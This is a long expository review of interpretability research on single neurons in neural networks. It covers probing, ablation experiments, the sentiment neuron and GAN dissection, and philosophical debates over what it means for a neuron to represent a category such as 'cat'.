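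Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found that judging a ranking of neurons by the performance of the probe that produced it confuses a good ranking with a good probe. They tested two kinds of probe on a multilingual version of BERT, for properties such as tense and grammatical gender. In some cases, one probe did better with a reversed ranking, which gave it the least relevant neurons first, than the other did with its own ranking.

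They also tested whether the model used the neurons. For Spanish gender, they shifted the activations of 50 neurons in one layer from the average for one gender towards the average for the other. The model then predicted the wrong word 49 per cent of the time, and 37 per cent of all its predictions were the right word in the wrong gender. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero caused errors only 1 per cent of the time, so a researcher who ran only that test would have concluded that the neurons hardly mattered.

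These 50 neurons came from a ranking that used no probe, only the difference between each neuron's average activations for the two genders. This ranking did worse than the others when Antverg and Belinkov judged it by probe accuracy, but usually better when they shifted activations. Part of that advantage comes from the test itself, because they made each shift proportional to the same difference in averages and so shifted the neurons at the top of this ranking the most. They shifted the highest-ranked neuron by eight times the difference, which may have put it well outside its normal range.

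Sparse probing limits how many neurons a probe can use. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used probes with at most k non-zero weights to look for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models. With k = 1, this is a search for a single selective neuron. Comparing different values of k shows how widely the information is spread, but not always why. If one neuron detects athletes poorly and five detect them well, the model may be using superposition, or it may have a separate neuron for each sport, in which case only one of the five would usually be active for any given athlete.

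The choice of counterexamples also limits what a probe can distinguish. If politicians' names are compared with other people's names, the probe cannot tell a neuron for politicians from one for politics in general. It cannot tell a neuron for politicians from one for people if the counterexamples are random words.

One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1-score above 0.95, even though titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the raw counts. The rest were on section headings, which are so rare among random words that they hardly affected the score. The paper also reports that switching off a neuron active in French text raised the smallest model's loss on French by 8 per cent and the largest model's by 0.2 per cent.

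### Whether probes hold up on new data

Probes are usually tested on held-out pictures or sentences from the same collection as their training data, so the test data contain the same accidental cues. A harder test uses a different kind of data, and recent results on such tests are mixed.

Several probes have turned out to depend on such cues. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes trained to tell true statements from false ones and found that they failed even on negated statements. According to *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for how well a learner writes a foreign language lost 37.9 per cent of their performance on new collections of essays. The paper attributes the loss to the probes' reliance on the language and topic of the essays.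 *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes for Google's language model had difficulty with long inputs and conversations of several turns.

Other probes worked well on data unlike their training data. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes trained on one kind of grammatical error often detected other kinds in other datasets. They were still more accurate on the kind they were trained on, by an average of 14.0 per cent at one point in the sentence and 6.6 per cent at another. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe that detects when a language model has mixed up which item belongs with which. Without retraining, the probe still outperformed the model's own confidence on all six models tested when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering material. When they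 made two changes at once, it did so on five of the six.

Success on new data is informative only if the new data break the link between the category and its likely cues. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) tests concept vectors this way. In its training data, an example's surroundings largely predict its label, so a vector can score well by tracking the surroundings alone. The test data weaken, remove or reverse that link. A vector that tracks only the surroundings should do no better than chance when the link is removed, and worse than chance when it is reversed.

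### Which claims each method supports

These methods can support the first three of the four claims in the opening section, but most examine a direction or a whole layer rather than a single neuron.

| Method | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Probe on a whole layer | An observer can detect cats from the layer. A control task helps to show how much of the work the probe did. |
| Probe on one neuron | The neuron responds more to cats, and an observer can detect cats from it. |
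| Amnesic probing | The network uses something in the directions removed. |
| Concept activation vectors | The output for a class is sensitive to the concept's direction, which is evidence of use. |

None of these methods can by itself support the fourth claim, that the activation represents cats and not something that accompanies them, because each relies on the experimenter's examples to define a cat. If every cat in those examples is on a sofa, the probe, the removed directions and the concept vector may all correspond to sofas instead.

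## What happens when selective neurons are switched off or changed

A selectivity score or a probe can show that an activation carries information about cats, but researchers have to change the network to find out whether it uses that information. The simplest change is ablation, which means switching neurons off. If a network relies mainly on its selective neurons, ablating them should reduce its performance more than ablating others. Morcos and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers in 2018 and found no such difference.

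Morcos and colleagues tested three networks. The smallest had two hidden layers and sorted handwritten digits. An 11-layer network sorted photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and a 50-layer network sorted photographs from ImageNet. In the smallest network, they set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much the loss on test images rose. In the two larger networks, they instead switched off one feature map at a time, which consists of all the copies of a filter across the image. They then compared the rise in loss with each neuron's or feature map's class-conditional mean selectivity.

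In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. Depth may explain part of that correlation, because selectivity rose from layer to layer while damage fell, which would produce a negative correlation even if the two were unrelated within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues examined the layers separately, nearly all of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship.

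"On the importance of single directions for generalization" concluded that highly selective neurons might harm a network, and that methods based on studying them might mislead. Consistent with this, batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations, made neurons less selective and networks less sensitive to ablation.

### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance was the wrong thing to measure. They used an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. One neuron in its conv5 layer responded to beds. Removing that neuron lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

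Both results can hold because overall accuracy is an average. Every kind of place had the same number of test photographs, so the falls for youth hostels and bedrooms together lower the overall figure by only

(23 + 15) / 365 ≈ 0.1 points

Removing a neuron can make a network much worse at a few classes while barely changing its average accuracy, especially since it also slightly improves performance on some others.

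Many neurons besides the bed neuron mattered to particular classes. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and more than half of the neurons in conv5 each lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points when removed. Zhou and colleagues also removed neurons one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, removing five neurons this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random neurons made almost no difference. Some of this contrast comes from the selection itself, since searching for damaging neurons finds them more often than picking at random.

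In a second, fairer comparison, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations, as in network dissection, and removed random mixtures of neurons one at a time. The worst-hit class usually lost less accuracy than when they removed a single neuron. The largest of 365 falls will be partly due to luck, but this is equally true for random mixtures and single neurons, so the comparison accounts for it.

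The two groups still disagreed about how well selectivity predicts the damage. Zhou and colleagues found that switching off more selective neurons tended to do more harm to the worst-hit class. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) replied in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that this correlation was significant but weak. Its magnitude was about 0.22, which would account for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in the rankings. Some highly selective neurons were critical to a class, but many were unimportant.

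Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict which class's accuracy would fall most when they removed a neuron. Predictions based on the neuron's selectivity for each class were right 38 per cent of the time, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes but still wrong in most cases.

### When several neurons carry the same information

Even a class-by-class test can miss a neuron that the network uses. Suppose two neurons both output 1 for cats and 0 for everything else, and a later layer answers "cat" if their sum is above 0.5. Removing either neuron still leaves a sum of 1 for every cat, so the network's answers don't change, but removing both makes it miss every cat. An experimenter who tested neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither.

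Training can encourage this kind of redundancy. Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, and Morcos and colleagues note that a network with enough capacity could withstand this by copying the same information into several neurons. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to conv5, removing any single neuron from that layer did much less harm to the worst-affected class. Fewer neurons also matched a recognisable concept, which suggests that dropout had spread the information out rather than made spare copies of selective neurons.

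*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a study by Amjad and colleagues that removed neurons both singly and in groups. Removing single neurons gave the same result as in 2018, but removing many together suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial. Testing every group is impossible, however, because a layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs and more than 10¹⁷ sets of ten.

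In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos avoided ablation altogether. They trained networks to be more or less selective from the start by adding a term to the loss:

loss = −Σ_c y_c log(ŷ_c) − α × S

Here ŷ_c is the probability the network assigns to class c, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the first term is the ordinary classification loss. S is the selectivity of the hidden neurons, averaged within each layer and then across layers. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it.

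| Network and data | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Lowered from 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Lowered from 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Lowered by a factor of about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Lowered by a factor of about 20 | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Lowered by a factor of 10 | Fell by about 1 point |

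Rewarding selectivity, by contrast, reduced accuracy. In ResNet18 even the smallest reward tested did so, and a strong one brought accuracy down to about 25 per cent.

These networks clearly did not need hidden neurons that favour a single class. But a network without such neurons may do the task in a different way, so this does not show that an ordinary network makes no use of the selective neurons it has.

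The penalty also applied only to class selectivity. The bed neuron would probably score lower on this measure than a neuron that responds only to bedrooms, because several kinds of place contain beds. Morcos and colleagues had similarly noted that their own study did not measure selectivity for features that several classes share.

The penalty could also have moved selectivity from single neurons to mixtures of them. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective mixture. Overall, these mixtures became less selective as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not merely moved. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the most selective mixture was about as selective as before. These layers, which are close to the output, still had mixtures that favoured a class even though their single neurons no longer did.

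### Selective neurons early in training

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, investigated why training produces class-selective neurons if they are mostly unnecessary, by tracking when they appear. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the training data. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

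Relative to the network's accuracy at the time, removing the most selective neurons in the early and middle layers did more harm in the first epochs of training than later. Even in those epochs, it did less harm than removing neurons at random. In the last group of layers, removing the most selective neurons did more harm than random removal throughout training.

Ranadive and colleagues also applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the early and middle layers, starting it at different times in training. A strong penalty from the beginning lowered final accuracy, but the same penalty made little difference when it started at the second epoch. They conclude that selective neurons in these layers are largely left over from an early stage when they helped the network learn.

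The study's evidence that early selectivity matters is somewhat indirect, because a penalty this strong may disrupt early learning in other ways. Strongly rewarding selectivity in the first epochs also made the network worse, and a mild penalty from the start had little effect. Still, the study gives a reason to expect that some neurons in a trained network will respond selectively to a class without contributing much to recognizing it.

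All of these networks were trained on labelled data, and the researchers measured selectivity for the same classes the networks were trained to name. A network trained on unlabelled data has no "cat" output whose accuracy could fall. To test whether such a network uses a neuron, researchers have to look at what it produces, such as text or pictures.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known example in text is the "sentiment neuron" that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) described in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte of text, which is usually one character. The network was an LSTM, which reads text one byte at a time and updates a list of numbers, here 4,096 of them, that summarises what it has read so far. Each of these numbers counts as a neuron.

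To find out whether the network had learned which reviews were favourable, Radford and colleagues trained a linear probe to classify labelled reviews as positive or negative from the network's 4,096 activations at the end of each review. They penalised the sum of the absolute values of the probe's weights, which tends to push the weights of unhelpful neurons to zero. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the researchers noticed how few neurons the probe used, looked closer, and found one that predicted sentiment very well by itself.

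A single threshold on this neuron's activation correctly classified 92.30 per cent of IMDB film reviews, while a probe on all 4,096 neurons reached 92.88 per cent. The activation also changed as the network processed the text, shifting sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous". In a sentence about how much "got lost in the film", it dropped after "lost" and dropped further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" is not negative in itself.

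Radford and colleagues then changed the neuron while the network was writing. With the activation fixed at 1 for every character, the network wrote praise for a hammock and a pair of trousers. At −1, it wrote complaints about broken products and wasted money. Some of the negative reviews also contained positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The paper includes only a handful of samples and gives no count of how often the steering worked. Even so, changing the neuron changed what the network wrote, and there was never evidence of this kind for the cat neuron.

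Radford and colleagues suggest that sentiment is probably useful for predicting what comes next in a review, which would explain why training produced the neuron. They also conclude from the small gap between 92.30 and 92.88 per cent that this one neuron holds almost all of the network's information about sentiment. That does not follow, because other neurons may also carry the same information.

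*On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) tested this by removing the neuron's activation and training a new classifier on the other 4,095.

| Neurons given to the classifier | Stanford film sentences | Rotten Tomatoes film sentences | Customer reviews | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
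| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Without the sentiment neuron, accuracy fell by less than one point on three of the collections and rose slightly on the fourth. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford sentences, each using 100 randomly chosen neurons. Most did better than the sentiment neuron alone, so the network had plenty of information about sentiment in other neurons. But the sentiment neuron did nearly as well as a random hundred, which means it held an unusual amount of that information for a single neuron.

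Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron from the classifier's input, not from the running language model. Their result shows that an observer can detect sentiment without the neuron, which concerns the second of the four claims in the opening section, but it does not show whether the language model needs the neuron. Even so, later papers often cite the result as an ablation of the sentiment neuron. Leavitt and Morcos, for instance, write that the ablation had minimal impact on the network's ability to detect sentiment.

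The difference matters in an LSTM because each step depends on the one before. The sentiment neuron could affect all the other neurons while the model read a review, so their final activations may contain some information that came from it. A real ablation would hold the neuron at a neutral value as the model reads, then measure how much worse the model predicts the rest of the review.

Donnelly and Roegiest also found a reason to question the neuron's label, or at least how broadly it applies. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the final activations fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent, barely better than guessing. Adding "Terrible" reduced it to 72.16 per cent. A classifier that used each neuron's average over the whole sentence was unaffected. IMDB reviews are about ten times longer, and it took ten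 added words to lower accuracy by a similar amount. Donnelly and Roegiest did not report this test for the sentiment neuron alone, but Radford and colleagues describe its activation as an estimate of local sentiment, so "the sentiment of the latest few words" may be a better label than "the reviewer's opinion".

Researchers can also manipulate sentiment in other language models, though it is not necessarily carried by one neuron. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that, in a range of models, a single direction in activation space captures most of the sentiment. Intervening on that direction affected the models' behaviour in artificial tasks and on the Stanford sentences.

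### Removing trees and windows from generated pictures

In image generators, the effect of an ablation is visible in the picture. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generative adversarial networks. In these, a generator turns random numbers into pictures and is trained to fool a second network, which is trained to distinguish those pictures from real photographs. Each generator learned from photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches or bedrooms, without labels for the objects in them.

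Bau and colleagues first looked for neurons whose active region matched an object, as network dissection does. They note that a neuron can match trees closely without causing the generator to draw them, so they also tested the neurons by intervention. For a set of neurons U and a type of object c, they measured

effect of U on c = (average amount of c with U switched on) − (average amount of c with U switched off)

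Switching the neurons off means setting them to zero, and switching them on means setting them to a fixed value typical of the object being studied. A separate network trained on labelled photographs measured how much of each picture the object covered. Most objects depended on several neurons, so the researchers searched for the set with the largest effect.

In the church generator, switching off more of the tree neurons removed more of the trees but left the buildings in place. In a conference-room generator, switching off 20 of the 512 neurons in a layer erased most of the people, and other sets of 20 did the same for curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were hard to remove from bedrooms, where the generator sometimes shrank them or replaced them with a painting.

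Bau and colleagues suggest that this reflects how essential the generator has learned each object is to a type of room. Conference rooms need chairs, and bedrooms almost always have windows. Redundancy could also explain it. If nearly every training picture contained a window, the generator may have learned to draw windows using more than 20 neurons. Removing larger sets of neurons would help to tell these explanations apart.

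When Bau and colleagues activated the same 20 door neurons at different places in church pictures, the generator drew doors whose size, angle and style suited the building. It drew them most readily where there was already a window or brickwork, and did not draw them in the sky or on trees. Later layers therefore combine the neurons' activation with information about the surroundings, which sometimes overrides it.

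A neuron's activation can also affect a network's output by making it worse. Bau and colleagues switched off 20 neurons that were active where generated pictures had visible flaws. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better, fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random neurons instead left it almost unchanged, at 43.17.

### What a positive or a null result supports

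If removing a neuron makes a network worse at recognising cats and at little else, that supports the third claim, that the network uses the neuron's activation. The evidence is stronger if removing other neurons or random directions does less damage, as in the experiments on places and on generated pictures.

If removing a neuron makes a network worse at recognizing cats, that does not establish that the neuron's activation stands for cats. For example, removing the bed neuron did the most harm to the network's ability to recognize youth hostels, but that does not make it a youth hostel neuron.

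If switching off a cat-selective neuron does not change the measured output, that output did not depend on the neuron while the rest of the network was intact. The neuron's activation may still carry information about cats, and the network may still use it. Other neurons may make up for the loss, or the experimenter may have measured an average that hides an effect on individual classes. A null result is stronger evidence if the experimenter has checked each class separately and also switched off the neurons likely to compensate.

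Leavitt and Morcos recommend stating in advance what each rival view predicts. For example, a network might recognise round objects with neurons that respond to curves. If it relies on single neurons, removing one should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective that neuron is. If it relies on combinations of neurons, removing a direction for curves that spans many neurons should lower accuracy more than removing any single neuron. A small effect in the first test and a large one in the second would then be evidence that the network relies on combinations. As with amnesic probing, the second test needs a control for how much activity it removes.

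Neither kind of ablation can show whether a network needed to develop selective neurons, because both remove the neurons after the other weights have adapted to them during training. This is why Leavitt and Morcos changed the training loss.

### How the replacement value can mislead

The result of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the neuron's activation. Morcos and colleagues warn that a value the neuron almost never takes would probably damage performance drastically. The damage would then show that the unusual value disrupts the network, but might not show much about what the neuron normally does.

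In their CIFAR-10 networks, setting feature maps to their average activations did more harm than setting them to zero, possibly because an average can be an unusual value for a neuron. For example, a neuron that outputs 0 for nine inputs out of ten and 10 for the other has an average of 1, which it never outputs. Zero is that neuron's normal output when its feature is absent, but it may be unusual for a neuron that is nearly always active.

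The choice of intervention can also hide a neuron's effect. The gender neurons that Antverg and Belinkov studied looked unimportant when set to zero, but shifting their activations suggested that they mattered.

Steering can also set a neuron to unusual values. Radford and colleagues held the sentiment neuron at the very end of its range for every character, whereas in real reviews its value rises and falls with the text. Their samples show that the neuron can control the sentiment of the generated text, but they don't show how much it normally does so.

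A gentler test copies the neuron's activation from one real input to another, such as from a negative review to a positive one, so that the value is one the network produces itself. The combination may still be unnatural, because this neuron now indicates a complaint while thousands of others still reflect praise. Changing the activation in small steps, starting within its usual range, helps reveal such problems. If the output shifts gradually from the first step, the network probably responds to the neuron this way in ordinary use. If the output changes only when the activation is far outside that range, the test shows that the neuron can affect the output but reveals little about whether it normally does.

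## What a neuron must do to stand for a category

Suppose that switching off a neuron makes a network fail to recognize cats but does no other harm. The network evidently uses the neuron to recognize cats, but the neuron may still stand for pointed ears, or for a kind of face that foxes also have. Philosophers use the word "content" for what a state stands for. They have argued for decades about what determines the content of brain states, and some now apply the resulting theories to neural networks.

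### Activity, use and error

Freiesleben sets two conditions for a part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active when the network receives an instance of the concept, and removing or altering it must remove or alter the concept's role in the network's predictions. For example, a part that represented addition would be active whenever the network added, and without it the network would fail at sums it could do before. Freiesleben uses "represent" in the sense that the letter m represents mass in Newton's law of gravity, so the definition does not require a network to have a mind.

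The cat neuron of 2012 only roughly met the first condition, since it sorted about three in four test pictures correctly, and nobody tested it for the second. Some neurons in image classifiers do better, but removing one lowers performance on a class by only around 8 per cent on average, which Freiesleben finds unconvincing. He infers that removing all 37 neurons that network dissection linked to aeroplanes in one network would probably do little harm to its recognition of aeroplanes. That does not follow, because the other 36 may compensate when only one is removed.

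Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science and proposes a test for each:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about a property. A probe should be able to read the property from them on inputs outside its training data.
- **Use.** The system uses that information for its task. If a researcher reduces the information and leaves information about other properties alone, the output should get worse in the expected way.
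- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can be wrong about the property. The researcher takes an input on which the system fails and changes the activations so that probes read the property correctly. If the output improves in the expected way, the original activations misrepresented the property.

Removing information that a model uses should change its output in the expected way. Suppose a language model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If removing information about whether the subject is singular makes the split 50–50, the model was using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, its output may be worse, but the change has nothing to do with singular and plural.

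Harding includes misrepresentation because researchers often appeal to representations to explain failures. A researcher might say, for example, that BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an activation can be wrong, and correlation alone doesn't make error possible. Baker and colleagues give the example of green leaves, which carry information about past sunlight but aren't thought to make mistakes about it.

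Error is not on every philosopher's list. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature:

1. The state carries information about the feature.
2. The system can exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables behaviour related to the feature that survives small changes in circumstances.
4. The state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

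These conditions exclude correlations that have no effect on behavior. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but the ink makes no difference to how anyone navigates by the map, so the map does not represent it. Likewise, a cat neuron that also carries information about sofas does not meet the conditions for representing sofas if nothing the network does involves sofas.

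Yetman does not require the behaviour to succeed. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but is still using the map. By the same reasoning, a neuron could represent cats even if the network reliably gets them wrong.

### Cats, foxes and pointed ears

If a neuron is active for cats and occasionally for a fox, it may represent cats and respond to the fox by mistake, which seems the natural reading, or it may represent "cat or fox" and be right both times. The observations fit both interpretations. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem (a disjunction is a statement with "or" in it). Landau and Keren (2026) apply it to neural networks in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. In their example, a horse in poor light triggers the brain activity that usually accompanies seeing a dog.

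Whether a response counts as an error depends on which content we assign to the neuron:

| Supposed content | Active for a fox | Inactive for a cat with folded ears |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Error | Error |
| Cat or fox | Correct | Error |
| Pointed ears | Correct | Correct |

Testing more pictures solves only part of the problem. If the neuron is inactive for cats with folded ears, then ears evidently affect its response. But we would expect that whether the neuron stands for pointed ears or stands for cats and detects them by their ears. Even with a complete list of the pictures that activate the neuron, we could not tell from the list which of them are mistakes. The content "whatever activates this neuron" would fit the list perfectly, and a neuron with that content could never be wrong.

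A response also has a chain of causes. Landau and Keren describe how light reflected from a dog forms an image on the retina before it affects the brain, and ask why the content should be the dog and not one of the later steps. In an image network, the last step before the first layer is a grid of pixel values, so a certain pattern of pixels is another candidate for what the cat neuron stands for. The neuron may track that pattern more closely than it tracks cats.

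Finding similar neurons in several networks would not establish what those neurons stand for. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, holds that large models come to represent the same underlying reality even when their training data differ. Its evidence is that larger and better models are increasingly alike in which inputs they treat as similar. Landau and Keren reply that two models can organise their inputs alike without this determining what any activation stands for. Two networks could both have a pointed-ears neuron that researchers mistake for a cat neuron. Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, which found that larger models are more likely to appear similar by chance and that many of the reported effects disappeared after correcting for this.

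### Whether training settles what counts as a mistake

One influential answer to Fodor is that content depends on function. A fire alarm set off by burnt toast still signals fire, because its function is to detect fires. Teleosemantic theories apply this idea to the mind. In Ruth Millikan's and Fred Dretske's versions, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it has that function because of its history. If evolution kept a brain state because it helped animals respond to foxes, the state represents foxes even when a dog sets it off.

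For Dretske, a state carries the information that a cat is present only if a cat really is present. If a state also had to carry that information to represent a cat as present, misrepresentation would be impossible, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes. Dretske therefore needs functions to explain error. A neuron that responds to a fox does not carry the information that a cat is present, but it may still have the function of carrying it, in which case its response is an error.

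Training a neural network, like natural selection, keeps what works. The philosopher Nicholas Shea counts both learning and natural selection among the processes that can stabilise a system's performance of a task. In Shea's account, an internal state represents something in the world when it has a relation to that thing that the system can exploit, such as correlation, and takes part in internal processes that help perform the task.

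Training with labels gives a fairly clear standard of error. If a picture labelled "fox" raises the network's output for "cat", the loss goes up, and the next weight update makes that output less likely. But this standard applies directly only to the output. A hidden neuron that responds to both animals may be responding just as training favoured, if other neurons help the network tell them apart.

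Without labels, the loss may even reward the response to the fox. Take an autoencoder neuron that adds a fixed pattern t, a face with pointed ears, to the rebuilt image in proportion to its activation a. Let x be a picture of a fox, scale x and t so that each has length 1, and let their overlap x · t be 0.8. If no other neuron contributes, the squared error is

‖x − at‖² = 1 − 1.6a + a²

The error is 1 when the neuron is inactive and 0.36 when its activation is 0.8. A penalty on activity as weak as the one used in 2012 would add only about 0.08. The network therefore still does much better if the neuron responds to the fox, and by the standard of this loss, staying inactive would be the mistake. If the network also had a neuron for foxes, the cat neuron's response might become wasteful, but the standard would still be how well the network rebuilds pictures, not whether they show cats.

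On a teleosemantic account, then, such a neuron more plausibly stands for a pattern shared by cats and foxes than for cats. The actual cat neuron of 2012 is a harder case. Training may have shaped when it was active, but its output seems to have fed into no later layer, so nothing in the network used it as a sign of anything.

A language model has a more helpful objective, because we can check its predictions against the text. Suppose the sentiment neuron described earlier has a positive activation after the sarcastic sentence "What a wonderful way to waste ninety minutes." If the network predicts praise and the review continues with complaints, its loss will be higher than if it had predicted complaints. A researcher could apply Harding's third test, without having to label the review as negative, by lowering the activation and checking whether the network predicts the rest of the review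 better.

We still could not tell from the test whether the neuron had misrepresented the reviewer's opinion or which words were likely to follow. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant treats language models as models in the scientific sense and argues that they represent a class of appropriate text that their makers have constructed, rather than representing the world directly. Ruyant's claim concerns whole models, but it fits better with a neuron that stands for a kind of text than with one that stands for an opinion.

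Harding avoids this dispute by having the researcher specify the task, so that a state represents something only relative to that task. The drawback is that one neuron could then stand for different things in different tasks. Current models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and people use them for tasks that none of those stages optimised them for. Baker and colleagues describe something similar in the brain, where an area that may have evolved to represent faces and objects is now used for reading.

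### A network without a history

If content depends on history, a system without the right history has no content. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by accident, an exact physical copy of a person. This "Swampman" would behave just as the person does, but according to classical teleosemantic theories, its states would not be about anything. Many philosophers count this against those theories.

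The untrained networks with face-selective neurons are a real counterpart of Swampman, since their responses do not come from learning. But they are much less troubling, because a network with random weights does nothing useful with faces. Swampman can do everything a person can, which makes it hard to deny that its states have content.

According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but holds that they could acquire it as Swampman learned from feedback. A random network's states could acquire content in the same way. If researchers trained a classifier on the network's activations to detect faces, the face-selective neurons would gain a role in a learned task without their own weights changing. They might then represent faces as part of the larger system, although they responded to the same pictures as before.

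### What later layers do with the fox

What a state represents may depend less on how it arose than on how the rest of the system uses it. Landau and Keren stress this point and see mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts work together, as a way to investigate it. Harding's tests suggest an experiment on a network that can name both cats and foxes. The researcher shows the network foxes that activate the cat neuron, lowers the neuron's activation to a value typical of other animals, and checks what happens to the network's answers.

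| Effect of lowering the activation | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The network recognises foxes better | Later layers treated the activation as a sign of a cat, so the response was probably an error. |
| The network recognises foxes worse | The activation helped to identify foxes, so the neuron probably stands for something the two animals share. |
| Nothing changes | The network does not rely on the neuron for foxes, or other neurons compensate. |

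This experiment would tell us more than a longer list of pictures, but even the first result has two possible explanations. The neuron may stand for cats and misrepresent the fox as one. Or it may stand for pointed ears, which the fox does have, and later layers may rely too heavily on pointed ears as a sign of a cat. Baker and colleagues call the second kind of failure misuse, because the information is accurate but the system uses it badly.

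Researchers have known for decades that an area of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and helps the frog catch prey. Some studies found that frogs hunt cardboard cutouts that share only the shape and movement of worms. Although researchers know a good deal about what the activity in this area does, they still disagree about whether it stands for prey, for something worm-shaped or for a small dark thing in motion.

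Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which of two properties a network represents if they go together in the training data and no intervention can change information about one without changing information about the other. Suppose that every animal with pointed ears in the training pictures was a cat, and every cat had pointed ears. Pictures of foxes could later show what activates the neuron, but nothing in training would determine whether a response to a fox was a mistake about cats or a correct response to ears.

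### Concepts or stand-ins for concepts

Philosophers also disagree about whether a neuron or network that passed such tests would have a concept. Ezequiel López-Rubio thinks that networks acquire visual concepts that nobody gave them. He explains that these arise because they are useful steps towards the network's final goal (quoted in Boge 2024, *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*). He applies the idea to image generators as well as classifiers. But according to Freiesleben, he does not address whether the resulting categories have objective standards of correctness, as proper concepts do.

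Cameron Buckner proposes that such categories could form through what he calls transformational abstraction. In this process, each layer of a convolutional network (one that applies the same filters across the image) changes the format of the input slightly, so that differences in position, angle or lighting matter progressively less. Different pictures of cats then produce similar activity in the later layers. Buckner does not claim that any single neuron stands for the category, or that the category matches a human concept.

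In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) is more cautious about what researchers can detect. He distinguishes a concept's extension, the things it applies to, from its meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts. A network that learns to detect aeroplanes in order to recognise both airfields and hangars seems to have learned something about how these concepts are related. But researchers identify the concept from a limited set of pictures, which several concepts may fit. A network that appears to detect aeroplanes may instead be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

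Räz calls the existing methods for detecting concepts unreliable and says that concepts are not represented only by individual neurons. Freiesleben therefore overstates Räz's view by listing him among those who find the evidence for concepts in single neurons compelling. Räz recommends checking whether methods with different weaknesses agree, and testing them on artificial pictures with labels for parts and textures as well as whole objects. For the cat neuron, such pictures could vary ears, fur and face shape separately. They would help show which of these the neuron responds to, but not which of its responses are mistakes.

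Boge thinks that networks have only "functional concept proxies", which play the same causal role as a concept in some tasks but not in others. Even an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person". Its designers put that proxy there, whereas deep networks can develop their own. Boge denies that these proxies are concepts mainly because concepts connect with one another and can gain new connections. A student who starts with only a vague idea of epigenetics can later link it to many other things. A network trained to minimise one fixed loss may learn to sort pictures of dogs without learning that dogs depend on legs.

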